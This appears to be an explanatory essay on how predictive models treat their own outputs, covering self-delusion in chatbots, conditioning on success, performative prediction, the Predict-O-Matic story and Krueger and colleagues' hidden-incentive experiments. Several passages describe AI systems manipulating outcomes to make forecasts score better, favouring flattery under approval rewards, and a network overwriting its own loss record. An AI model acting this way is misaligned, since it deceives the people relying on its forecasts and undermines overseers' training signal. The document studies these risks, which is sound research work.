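Douglas and colleagues describe how a language model can make the same error. A user asks about a research paper, and the model samples "Maxwell" as the author's name, which had a probability of, say, 10 percent. In the training text, people who name a paper's author have usually seen the paper, so the name is usually right. With "Maxwell" now in its input, the model may continue as those people would and confidently describe Maxwell's other work, even though the chance that Maxwell wrote the paper is still 10 percent.

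To avoid the error, the model would have to treat its own tokens differently from the user's. Let the user write $x_1$, the model $x_2$ and the user $x_3$, and let $\theta$ stand for the facts that the model can't see. Ortega and colleagues give the correct probabilities for these facts as

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\mathrm{do}(x_2),x_3)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

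Ordinary conditioning would include one more factor, $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$, and so would treat the model's own words as evidence about $\theta$. The user's reply is still evidence, so the model should change its answer if the user writes that the author was someone else. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food chatbot that fails to do this. A customer corrects it twice, but it keeps returning to its claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

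This could account for some of the false statements that chatbots make and then defend, but neither paper tests it on a large language model. The chat template marks which turns are the model's own, so a chat model could in principle learn not to treat its own statements as evidence. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, tuned models gave higher percentages to their own answers, which suggests that they haven't learned this well, but they may simply have learned to sound sure of themselves.

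### An expert who corrects the model

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train the difference, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The model gives probabilities for what the expert would do next.
2. The model samples an action of its own and carries it out.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and log loss scores the model's probabilities against that action.
4. The world responds to the model's action, and ordinary log loss trains the model to predict the response.

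The expert can see the hidden facts, but the model acts without seeing them, so its actions carry no information about them. The model learns this from what happens after it acts. It ends up imitating the expert as well as it can from its observations, while treating its own past actions as interventions. The method uses log loss throughout and needs no reward.

The expert has to be present while the model makes its own attempts, which is expensive. Old records can't replace the expert. If the model sells where the record shows a purchase, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. A different record that begins with a sale can't fill that gap, because the expert probably made that sale on a day when the price was about to fall. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from records alone.

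### Three cards

Users often want better play than an imitation of an average player would give them. A Decision Transformer is a network trained on records of play that include the reward each player went on to receive. To get good play, the user enters a high reward, and the network outputs the actions it predicts for players who received that reward. Similarly, a user can prompt a base model with text that introduces its next answer as an expert's work.

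Douglas and colleagues found a second problem with this approach, one that arises even when the model can see everything about the world. They explain it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with a probability of 1/2, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose every card at random:

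| Cards | Share of random players | Chance of winning | Share who play this and win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Diamond first, at least one heart later | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Altogether, 3/8 of the players win. A third of the winners opened with a diamond, since 1/8 divided by 3/8 is 1/3. So when the user conditions the model on winning, it has a 1/3 chance of opening with a diamond and a 2/3 chance of opening with a heart.

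This accurately predicts what winners did, but it's a poor way to play. After a diamond, the conditioned model always chooses two more diamonds, because every winner who opened with a diamond did the same, and it always wins. After a heart, it wins half the time. Overall it wins 2/3 of its games, which is better than the random players but worse than a player who always picks diamonds. Greedy decoding lowers its win rate to 1/2, because the model then always opens with a heart.

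The model favors hearts because few of the players it learned from followed a diamond with two more. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model's first move depends on how the players in its training data would continue, but its later moves are those of a much better player. The opening diamond seems to be evidence of a careless player, just as the model's action in the trading example seemed to be evidence about the price.

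Now retrain the model on its own games and condition it on winning again. The games it learns from no longer contain careless continuations. Every game that opens with a diamond wins, compared with half of those that open with a heart, so conditioning on a win doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Games that the model learned from | Probability of opening with a diamond, given a win | Share of games it then wins |
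|---|---|---|
| Random players' games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Its own games, first retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Its own games, second retraining | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Its own games, third retraining | 4/5 | 9/10 |

After ten retrainings, the odds are 512 to 1 in favor of a diamond. In this game, each retraining amounts to counting one more win with the same three cards as evidence. Lowering $\beta$ under a KL penalty has a similar effect.

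### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues generalize the card game as follows. Let $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ be the policy that results from conditioning $\pi$ on success, so that $\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a player who follows $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that this player goes on to win. The incoherence of $\pi$ is the total divergence between the two over all states:

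$$\kappa(\pi)=\sum_s \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

It is zero when conditioning on a win changes nothing, which means that the policy already plays as its own winners do. The theorem says that applying $\mathcal{G}$ again and again leads to an optimal policy, and that the incoherence approaches zero. It assumes that:

- the states, the actions and the number of steps are all finite
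- the process is Markov, so the current state contains everything from the past that matters
- the only reward is a success or failure at the end
- the starting policy gives every action a positive probability in every state

The proof works backward from the last move. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies each action's probability by its chance of leading to success and then rescales. After $k$ rounds, the probability of a last move $a$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{success}\mid a)^k$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. As $k$ grows, the best moves take up nearly all the probability, while equally good moves keep their original ratio. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the move before it leads to success about as often as it would under perfect play, so the same argument applies to that earlier move.

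Incoherence does not always fall from one round to the next. In the card game, the opening move contributes 0.082 bits of incoherence for the random players, 0.085 after the first round of conditioning, 0.082 after the second and 0.063 after the third.

The last assumption explains why greedy decoding would be a mistake during retraining. A model that always opened with a heart would produce no games with a diamond opening, so it could never learn that opening with a diamond would win. The theorem also assumes that each round is exact, but a real network learns from a limited number of games.

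The assumption about success and failure matters when users condition on a large reward instead. Suppose a risky investment gains 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe one always gains 2. A model conditioned on a gain of 10 always takes the risky investment and makes nothing on average. Ortega and colleagues describe this kind of planning as another delusion. The user chose the goal, but the model processes it as if it were evidence about the hidden state of the world, in this case that the market will rise.

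Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own actions also removes the delusion in the trader's problem. The model trades at random, records the results and learns that half of its purchases lose money. This doesn't require the expert's information, but the hidden facts must vary independently of the model's actions, as the price does here. The model stops predicting a guaranteed profit, but its trades are no better than before because it still can't predict whether the price will rise or fall.

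### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with two small transformers. In the padlock game, a player flips one of 15 switches at a time until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, and the last five are chosen at random for each game. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and needed at most 15 moves.

A model trained on these games can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the rest. An expert who flips one of the last five switches puts it in its correct position, so the model learns to predict that the padlock will open after a few such flips. It makes the same prediction when it has picked the switches itself. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, it might try four of the eight possible settings and then give a probability close to 100 percent that the padlock opens.

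The researchers measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the correct probabilities. Training the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced this divergence from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The share of padlocks the model opened hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the retraining mainly corrected the model's forecasts, as in the trading example. Starting with expert games was still worthwhile, because a model trained only on random play opened 0.05 percent of padlocks.

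In the tic-tac-toe experiment, the model learned from all 255,168 possible games. The researchers then conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 10,000 games, trained the model further on them, and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned on victory | 0.5725 | 0.3325 |
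| Conditioned on victory | 0.7125 | 0.6150 |
| Conditioned, after one round of retraining | 0.8225 | 0.6775 |
| Conditioned, after two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 |

The model moved first in all the retraining games, but it also got better at moving second. It was still far from optimal, since a careful player who moves first beats a random opponent nearly every time. The measured incoherence didn't fall steadily. For the player who moves first, it was 4.48 before retraining, 4.05 after one round and 4.63 after two. These figures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decrease only in the limit, but they mean the higher scores aren't direct evidence that retraining made the model more coherent.

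A perfect predictor of the expert trader would lose money on half its trades, and a perfect predictor of the random card players would usually open with the wrong card. A larger network or more records from the same people wouldn't help, because the predictions about those people are already correct. Feedback on the model's own actions helps because it changes whom the predictions are about. Douglas and colleagues suggest that RLHF and similar methods, which also train a model on its own outputs, improve chatbots partly for this reason, but they haven't tested this on large language models.

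### Agents that predict themselves

Retraining brings a model's forecasts into line with its play one round at a time, but an agent could also learn to predict its own actions continuously. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) studies such an agent in theory. The paper starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations, then searches through all possible future actions for those with the highest expected reward.

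Their agent, Self-AIXI, replaces this search with a forecast of its own behavior. It keeps a weighted set of policies that it might be following and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. It then chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $\xi$ is its forecast of the environment and $\zeta$ is its forecast of itself. $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as what $\zeta$ would have done on average, and $\zeta$ then learns from that action. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this process to temporal-difference learning, a common method in which an agent repeatedly corrects its estimates of future reward. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, self-prediction did better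 than planning in three environments and equally well in two others.

Self-AIXI predicts its later moves from its own record, so its predictions can improve as its play improves. Retraining fixes predictions in the card game in the same way, but this fix works only for situations the agent reaches. Suppose a simple agent of this type plays the card game repeatedly, cares only about the current game, and learns about each situation separately. At first, it predicts that it will choose later cards at random. It expects to win a quarter of the time after a diamond and half the time after a heart, so it opens with a heart. It never sees what it would do after a diamond, so its forecast for diamonds never changes and it always opens with a heart.

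Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, assuming that the set of policies includes the agent's own and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this second condition means that the agent's play isn't much further from optimal after moves it avoids than after moves it makes. The card player doesn't meet this condition, but they conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), following a criticism by Wyeth, calls the assumptions unjustified and has the agent sometimes act at random instead.

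Random moves solve the card player's problem. If it plays a random card 10 percent of the time, it will sometimes open with a diamond. It will then usually choose two more, since that is its only way to win. Later random moves lose some of these games, but it still wins about 90 percent of them. Once its predictions of its own play reflect this, it prefers to open with a diamond.

Self-AIXI avoids the trader's delusion differently, by keeping its forecast of itself separate from its forecast of the environment, so its own purchase is evidence only about its own habits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that, under one definition of $Q$, Self-AIXI follows causal decision theory, looking one step ahead. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, while its rival, evidential decision theory,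 recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use a single forecast for both their observations and their own actions, so an action can be evidence about the world. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the other copy's choice fixed and defects, since it gets more by defecting whatever the other copy does. An agent that conditions on its choice expects the other copy to choose the same action, so it cooperates to get 3 instead of 1.

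This differs from the trading model's mistake because the two copies run the same procedure, so their choices are correlated, whereas the trading model's random purchases have no connection with the price. An agent that has learned from its own purchases can safely condition on them, since it has seen that profits follow only half the time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge to the truth if the agents initially give positive probability to the true description of the world, including themselves. The guarantee covers only what the agents go on to observe, so, like the card player, they could remain wrong about actions they never try.

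Meulemans and colleagues also point out that current AI agents built on large pretrained models predict both their own actions and what they will observe. The network trained on terminal sessions likewise predicts both the engineers' commands and the computer's responses. An engineer who deletes a folder has probably checked for a backup, so few of the recorded sessions show anything going wrong afterwards. But when a program samples the same command from the network, nobody has checked for a backup. The network can learn this difference from sessions in which the commands were sampled from it.

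## When outputs change later inputs

When a program runs commands sampled from the terminal network, the computer's next response depends on what the network wrote. If the network deletes a folder, it will soon read error messages about missing files. The claim about feedback can mean only that a model's outputs change what it reads later, or it can mean that training also rewards the model for changing it. Training would have to include such a reward to favor steering.

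### Three loops

A model's outputs can affect its later inputs within a single reply, within a deployment, and from one training run to another.

Within a reply, the network reads its own earlier tokens. A model that opens with "1, 2, 3," has made its next few tokens easy to predict. Pretraining can't reward this trick, because the next token comes from a document that someone has already written. Reinforcement learning on whole replies can reward it, if numbered answers tend to score well. (A model can also mistake its own tokens for evidence, as with the guessed author, but that error doesn't require a reward.)

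During deployment, users answer the model's questions, search engines return results for its queries, and tests of its code pass or fail. Neither pretraining on recorded sessions nor Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching credits a command for the response that followed it, although the model does act during counterfactual teaching. If developers instead reward the model when the tests pass at the end of a long task, training favors commands for their effects. Rewarding the user's approval at the end of a conversation similarly favors any earlier remark that increased that approval, including flattery.

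The longest loop runs through the training data, when a later model learns from text that an earlier model wrote or that people wrote under its influence. The hospital's network changed the notes that the hospital later used to retrain it, but the training did not reward it for this. To reward such an effect, someone would have to compare networks by results that included their effects on the data, and keep the best.

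| Loop | When it exists | When training rewards exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a reply | Software feeds sampled tokens back to the network | A reward for the whole reply credits its early tokens |
| Within a deployment | Users or tools respond to the output | A reward that comes after the response credits the output |
| Across training runs | Later data contain the model's text or its effects | Developers or software select models by results that include those effects |

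### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and stock prices also change what drivers and traders do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats every prediction about people as performative.

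Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\ell$ for its loss, and $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise once people act on the model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The parameters appear twice in the formula for this risk, so a model's risk can be lower either because it predicts better or because it makes the data easier to predict.

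A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produced itself:

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

To test for stability, we hold the data fixed and vary the candidate parameters. Retraining a stable model on its own data would therefore return the same model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well in hindsight on the data the model has induced. Optimality is a counterfactual claim because it compares the model with other models, each tested on the data it would have induced.

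Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step cycle in which someone optimizes a model and its deployment then shifts the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the cycle converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too sharply to the model's parameters. Otherwise, it may never converge. Suppose a traffic app predicts a 90 percent chance of a jam on a road, and so many drivers avoid the road that the true chance falls to 10 percent. After retraining, the app predicts 10 percent, the drivers come back, and the chance returns to 90 percent.

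### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run, and nervous readers withdraw their money, so that the true probability of a run becomes $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$.

A statistician who ignores this effect starts with a forecast of 10 percent. The newspaper publishes it for many similar banks, and 18 percent of them have runs. She refits her forecast to 18 percent, and the next batch of banks has runs 24.4 percent of the time. Each refit moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50 percent, where it settles. At that point half the banks have runs, so the forecast is accurate and performatively stable.

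A second statistician chooses the announcement with the lowest log loss, counting its effect on depositors:

| Announced probability | True probability of a run | Average log loss (natural units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

Announcing either about 0.04 or about 0.96 gives the lowest log loss. Both announcements are inaccurate, but they make the outcome more certain, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. The loss is the same for both, though depositors would much prefer 0.04.

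The stable forecast of 50 percent scores worse than any other announcement from 1 to 99 percent. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes another case, in which methods for finding stable models converge to a maximum of the performative risk.

The slope of the log loss shows why the statisticians disagree. When we count the forecast's effect, the slope is

$$\frac{p-f(p)}{p(1-p)}\;+\;0.8\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

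The fraction compares the forecast with the true probability. The logarithmic term is the change in loss caused by the forecast's effect on depositors. Refitting treats the outcomes as fixed, so it leaves that term out. At a forecast of 40 percent, the true probability is 42 percent and the fraction is −0.08, so refitting raises the forecast. The logarithmic term is +0.32, which outweighs the fraction, so training that includes both terms lowers the forecast.

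Both statisticians' systems output one probability, and both statisticians use log loss. The difference is whether training credits the forecast for its effect on the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues note that one can recast any performative prediction problem as reinforcement learning. If a forecaster samples its announcements, waits for the outcome and receives minus the log loss as a reward, policy-gradient training will push it toward 0.04 or 0.96. The reward in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' experiment was also based on log-probabilities, but their model could not change the outcomes it predicted because the documents were fixed.

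### Scoring rules and self-fulfilling forecasts

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is guaranteed to reward honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when it does. They call a forecast $p$ a fixed point, or self-fulfilling, if $f(p) = p$, where $f(p)$ is what the forecaster believes after forecasting $p$. This is their standard of honesty, because people can rely on such a forecast when they decide what to do.

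They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point isn't the forecast with the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 almost never has the best score.

The errors can be large even when the gain in score is tiny. Suppose the true probability of a bank run is $0.245 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the announced probability. The honest forecast is then 49 percent, with an average Brier score of 0.250. Announcing zero improves the score to 0.245, even though runs then happen 24.5 percent of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found that the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

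When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. But such a rule has to penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might forecast events with a probability near 1/2 much less accurately than events with a probability near 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest when there are three or more outcomes.

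Changing the training procedure works better. The trainer can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast, then update them and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this process leads to fixed points. The statistician did this when she refitted her forecast. Prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader has little influence on the price.

Honesty doesn't determine which fixed point the process reaches. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank example, the influence of the forecast follows a curve with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Refitting that starts below 60 percent settles at 10, and refitting that starts above it settles at 90. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality, and questions whether that makes the predictor valuable.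 A newspaper that always announced 90 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but there would be nine times as many bank runs as there would be if it always announced 10 percent. Refitting reaches the higher figure because of where the statistician happened to start, and not for any purpose.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Similar worries appear in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story in Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), a sequence of forum posts. In the story, a forecasting system built for accuracy ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* distinguishes several problems in it:

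- People act on the system's forecasts of stocks and elections, so the forecasts come true.
- An orderly world is easier to predict, so the system has reason to make the world more orderly, even if the order is terrible.
- A prediction market rewards traders who bet on an unlikely event and then cause it.
- A part of the system learns to think strategically. Its manipulations cost some accuracy, but learning preserves it because its other predictions are so useful.

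The post also gives real examples, some speculative. In 2014, one forecast was for up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. That forecast may have helped prevent this outcome by prompting an international response. In 2016, confident forecasts of a win for Hillary Clinton may have reduced turnout among her supporters. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win, and that this had influenced his decision to tell Congress about the reopened investigation into her emails.

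An older analysis of election polls, which the post quotes, proves that a pollster can always find at least one prediction that will come true after publication without changing the winner. There may also be predictions that come true only because publishing them changes the winner, and a pollster could publish one of these and still have a perfect record.

These cases show that forecasts have effects, but not that any forecaster chose its forecasts for those effects. The story's strategic predictor also requires a learning process that favors influence. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that a predictor need not treat itself as special in its model of the world. If it doesn't, it may never work out what its own forecasts will do. Hubinger disagreed with him in the comments.

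### What supervised learning credits

*Partial Agency*, the opening essay of Demski's sequence, explains why ordinary supervised learning doesn't favor giving a slightly worse answer to one question to make a later question much easier, even when a network could affect its own training data in this way. After the first answer, the gradient weakens whatever computation produced the error. After the later answer, it strengthens whatever computation took advantage of the easier question, which need not be the computation that made the question easier.

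A computation that makes a later question easy could survive if it also answers that question. But any other part of the network that can answer the easy question gets the same benefit without the earlier penalty for manipulation. Over time, these other parts should outgrow the one that manipulates. Demski compares this to a stop-gradient, an instruction in training code that blocks the gradient along one path. The statistician who refits her forecast does the same when she leaves out the term for the forecast's influence.

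Reinforcement learning avoids this obstacle by crediting actions for later rewards, but only within limits, because training usually divides experience into episodes or discounts distant rewards. If a chatbot receives one reward per conversation, and training credits only that conversation's tokens, the reward does not reinforce outputs for changing what the user asks next week.

Demski warns that none of this rules out a network that has learned to optimize for a goal of its own. In the comments, Wei Dai gives the example of a network that comes to care about the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. It would answer well during training, but once it was capable enough it might find a way to overwrite the number. Another commenter thinks this unlikely, because training should favor goals that are simpler to represent than the contents of a particular memory location. The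 gradient argument doesn't settle this dispute, because both commenters are discussing goals a network might develop even if training never rewarded it for steering its later inputs.

### An experiment with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own data. The paper calls an incentive present if exploiting that influence would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive, even when the loss or reward stays the same.

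In their supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss at the current step. If the learner instead predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly. When that variance would otherwise be 1, this raises the expected loss by a little over 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never made this trade.

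The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. In large populations, the learners now often made the sacrifice. Learners that had made it earlier faced easier data when their scores were compared, so the selection step copied them, even though each learner's own gradient still did not include the later benefit.

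The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. The researchers set the agent to value only the present reward, so it should defect. A simple policy-gradient agent did so, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

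Even without a population, Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action, failed this test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in those three. An agent's current move usually matches its last one, so most of the rewards it sees are −1/2 for defecting twice and 0 for cooperating twice. Cooperating then looks better than it is, because the agent credits its current move with the benefit of the last one. The trading model made a similar mistake when it treated its purchases as evidence about the price. So an objective that ignores the future doesn't guarantee that the learner will behave as if it ignores the future.

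Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. The recommender's choices therefore affect its later inputs whatever the algorithm, and the audience typically ended up with a single type of user. Over 20 runs, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests more. When the researchers compared learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above 60 percent accuracy. Below that, it changed the users less than ordinary training did.

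Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any sacrifice it makes benefits another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in both simple tests, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It didn't work well in the recommender.

The experiments are small and artificial, and none uses a language model. But a company that releases several versions of a language model and keeps the one that performs best with users is running a selection step much like the one in population-based training. That selection could favor influence on users even if every version had learned only from log loss.

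### When models write the corpus

The case for harmless pretraining is strongest when the corpus was written before the model existed. As janus argued, steering can't lower the training loss in that case, so the incentive to steer is absent in Krueger and colleagues' terms. Once a model's text enters the next model's corpus, the incentive is present for any process that compares results across model generations. The incentive stays hidden as long as each training run treats its corpus as fixed.

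Many developers now train models partly on text that language models generated. DeepSeek did this for its distilled models, and some developers add synthetic instructions to pretraining data. Models also affect training text indirectly, as when someone learns an explanation from a chatbot and repeats it in a paper that enters a later corpus.

This indirect route can favor some outputs over others without any reward. Suppose a model explains a formula in two ways, A and B, equally often, and readers repeat A twice as often as B. If all later text about the formula comes from these readers, two thirds of it will use A. The next model matches that share, and its readers then raise A to four fifths. The odds of A over B double with each generation and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten. If half the text instead comes from people who have never read a model's output and use A and B equally often, A's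 share levels off at about 64 percent.

Each model in this example only fits its corpus and gains nothing from having influenced it. The repeated process still selects the explanation that spreads best, whether or not it is the clearest or even correct. The second statistician's training instead selects whatever lowers the log loss. Explanation A would spread just as well even if it made later text harder to predict.

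### Whether next-token prediction is a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models don't have goals because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggests that a language model's goal is next-token prediction. Sutton replies, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so by his definition a system that only predicts accurately isn't intelligent.

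Sutton also says that language models have no real predictions about the world, because they learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen after they say it. An unexpected response from a user doesn't change the model's parameters. Patel objects that a model can predict a user's reply if asked, and that models notice and correct their own mistakes while working through a problem. Sutton doesn't count this as learning from surprise, because the user's reply doesn't lead the model to adjust.

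Sutton describes pretraining accurately, but he also describes the next token as what the model should say. That treats the token as an action, which fits deployment better than pretraining. A chatbot's tokens change the world when people or software act on them, and the effects can reach its later inputs or the next model's training data. Effects currently take a long time to reach a model through training, because developers train models only occasionally and on data that are already old. Models that learned continuously would be trained on the effects of their own outputs much sooner.

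Deployment therefore provides the feedback that Sutton says is missing, but this doesn't by itself give the model a goal. The hospital's network changed what doctors prescribed without any training that favored the change. Sutton's requirement also seems too strict for goals in general, since a meteorologist can aim to forecast rain accurately without affecting the weather. His argument supports the narrower conclusion that pretraining on a fixed corpus doesn't select for changing the world. He accepts that models trained to solve mathematics problems have, in some way, been given the goal of finding a proof, but he doubts that this extends to the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

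### Forecasters without a stake

Some researchers want to use a powerful predictor without giving it an incentive to influence what it predicts. Refitting to outcomes removes the term for influence, but the newspaper's forecast still affects depositors. Another approach, which Oesterheld and colleagues attribute to earlier work on AI oracles, is to ask the predictor about a world that its answer can't affect.

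The newspaper could ask for the probability of a run if it publishes nothing. Suppose this probability is 10 percent. To train the forecaster, the newspaper keeps some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, and scores only those. Nobody reads a sealed forecast, so the forecaster can't improve its score by influencing depositors, and the best answer is 10 percent. If the newspaper then publishes that answer, the chance of a run rises to 18 percent. The answer is still correct for the unpublished case, but a reader who took it as a forecast of what will happen after publication would underestimate the risk.

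Sealing a forecast keeps only that forecast from affecting the outcome. If the newspaper publishes other forecasts about the same bank, they can influence depositors and so change the outcome used to score the sealed one. Selecting the forecasters with the best sealed scores could then favor those whose published forecasts had made the bank more predictable. To prevent this, the newspaper would have to score each forecaster on banks that the forecaster's published forecasts couldn't affect.
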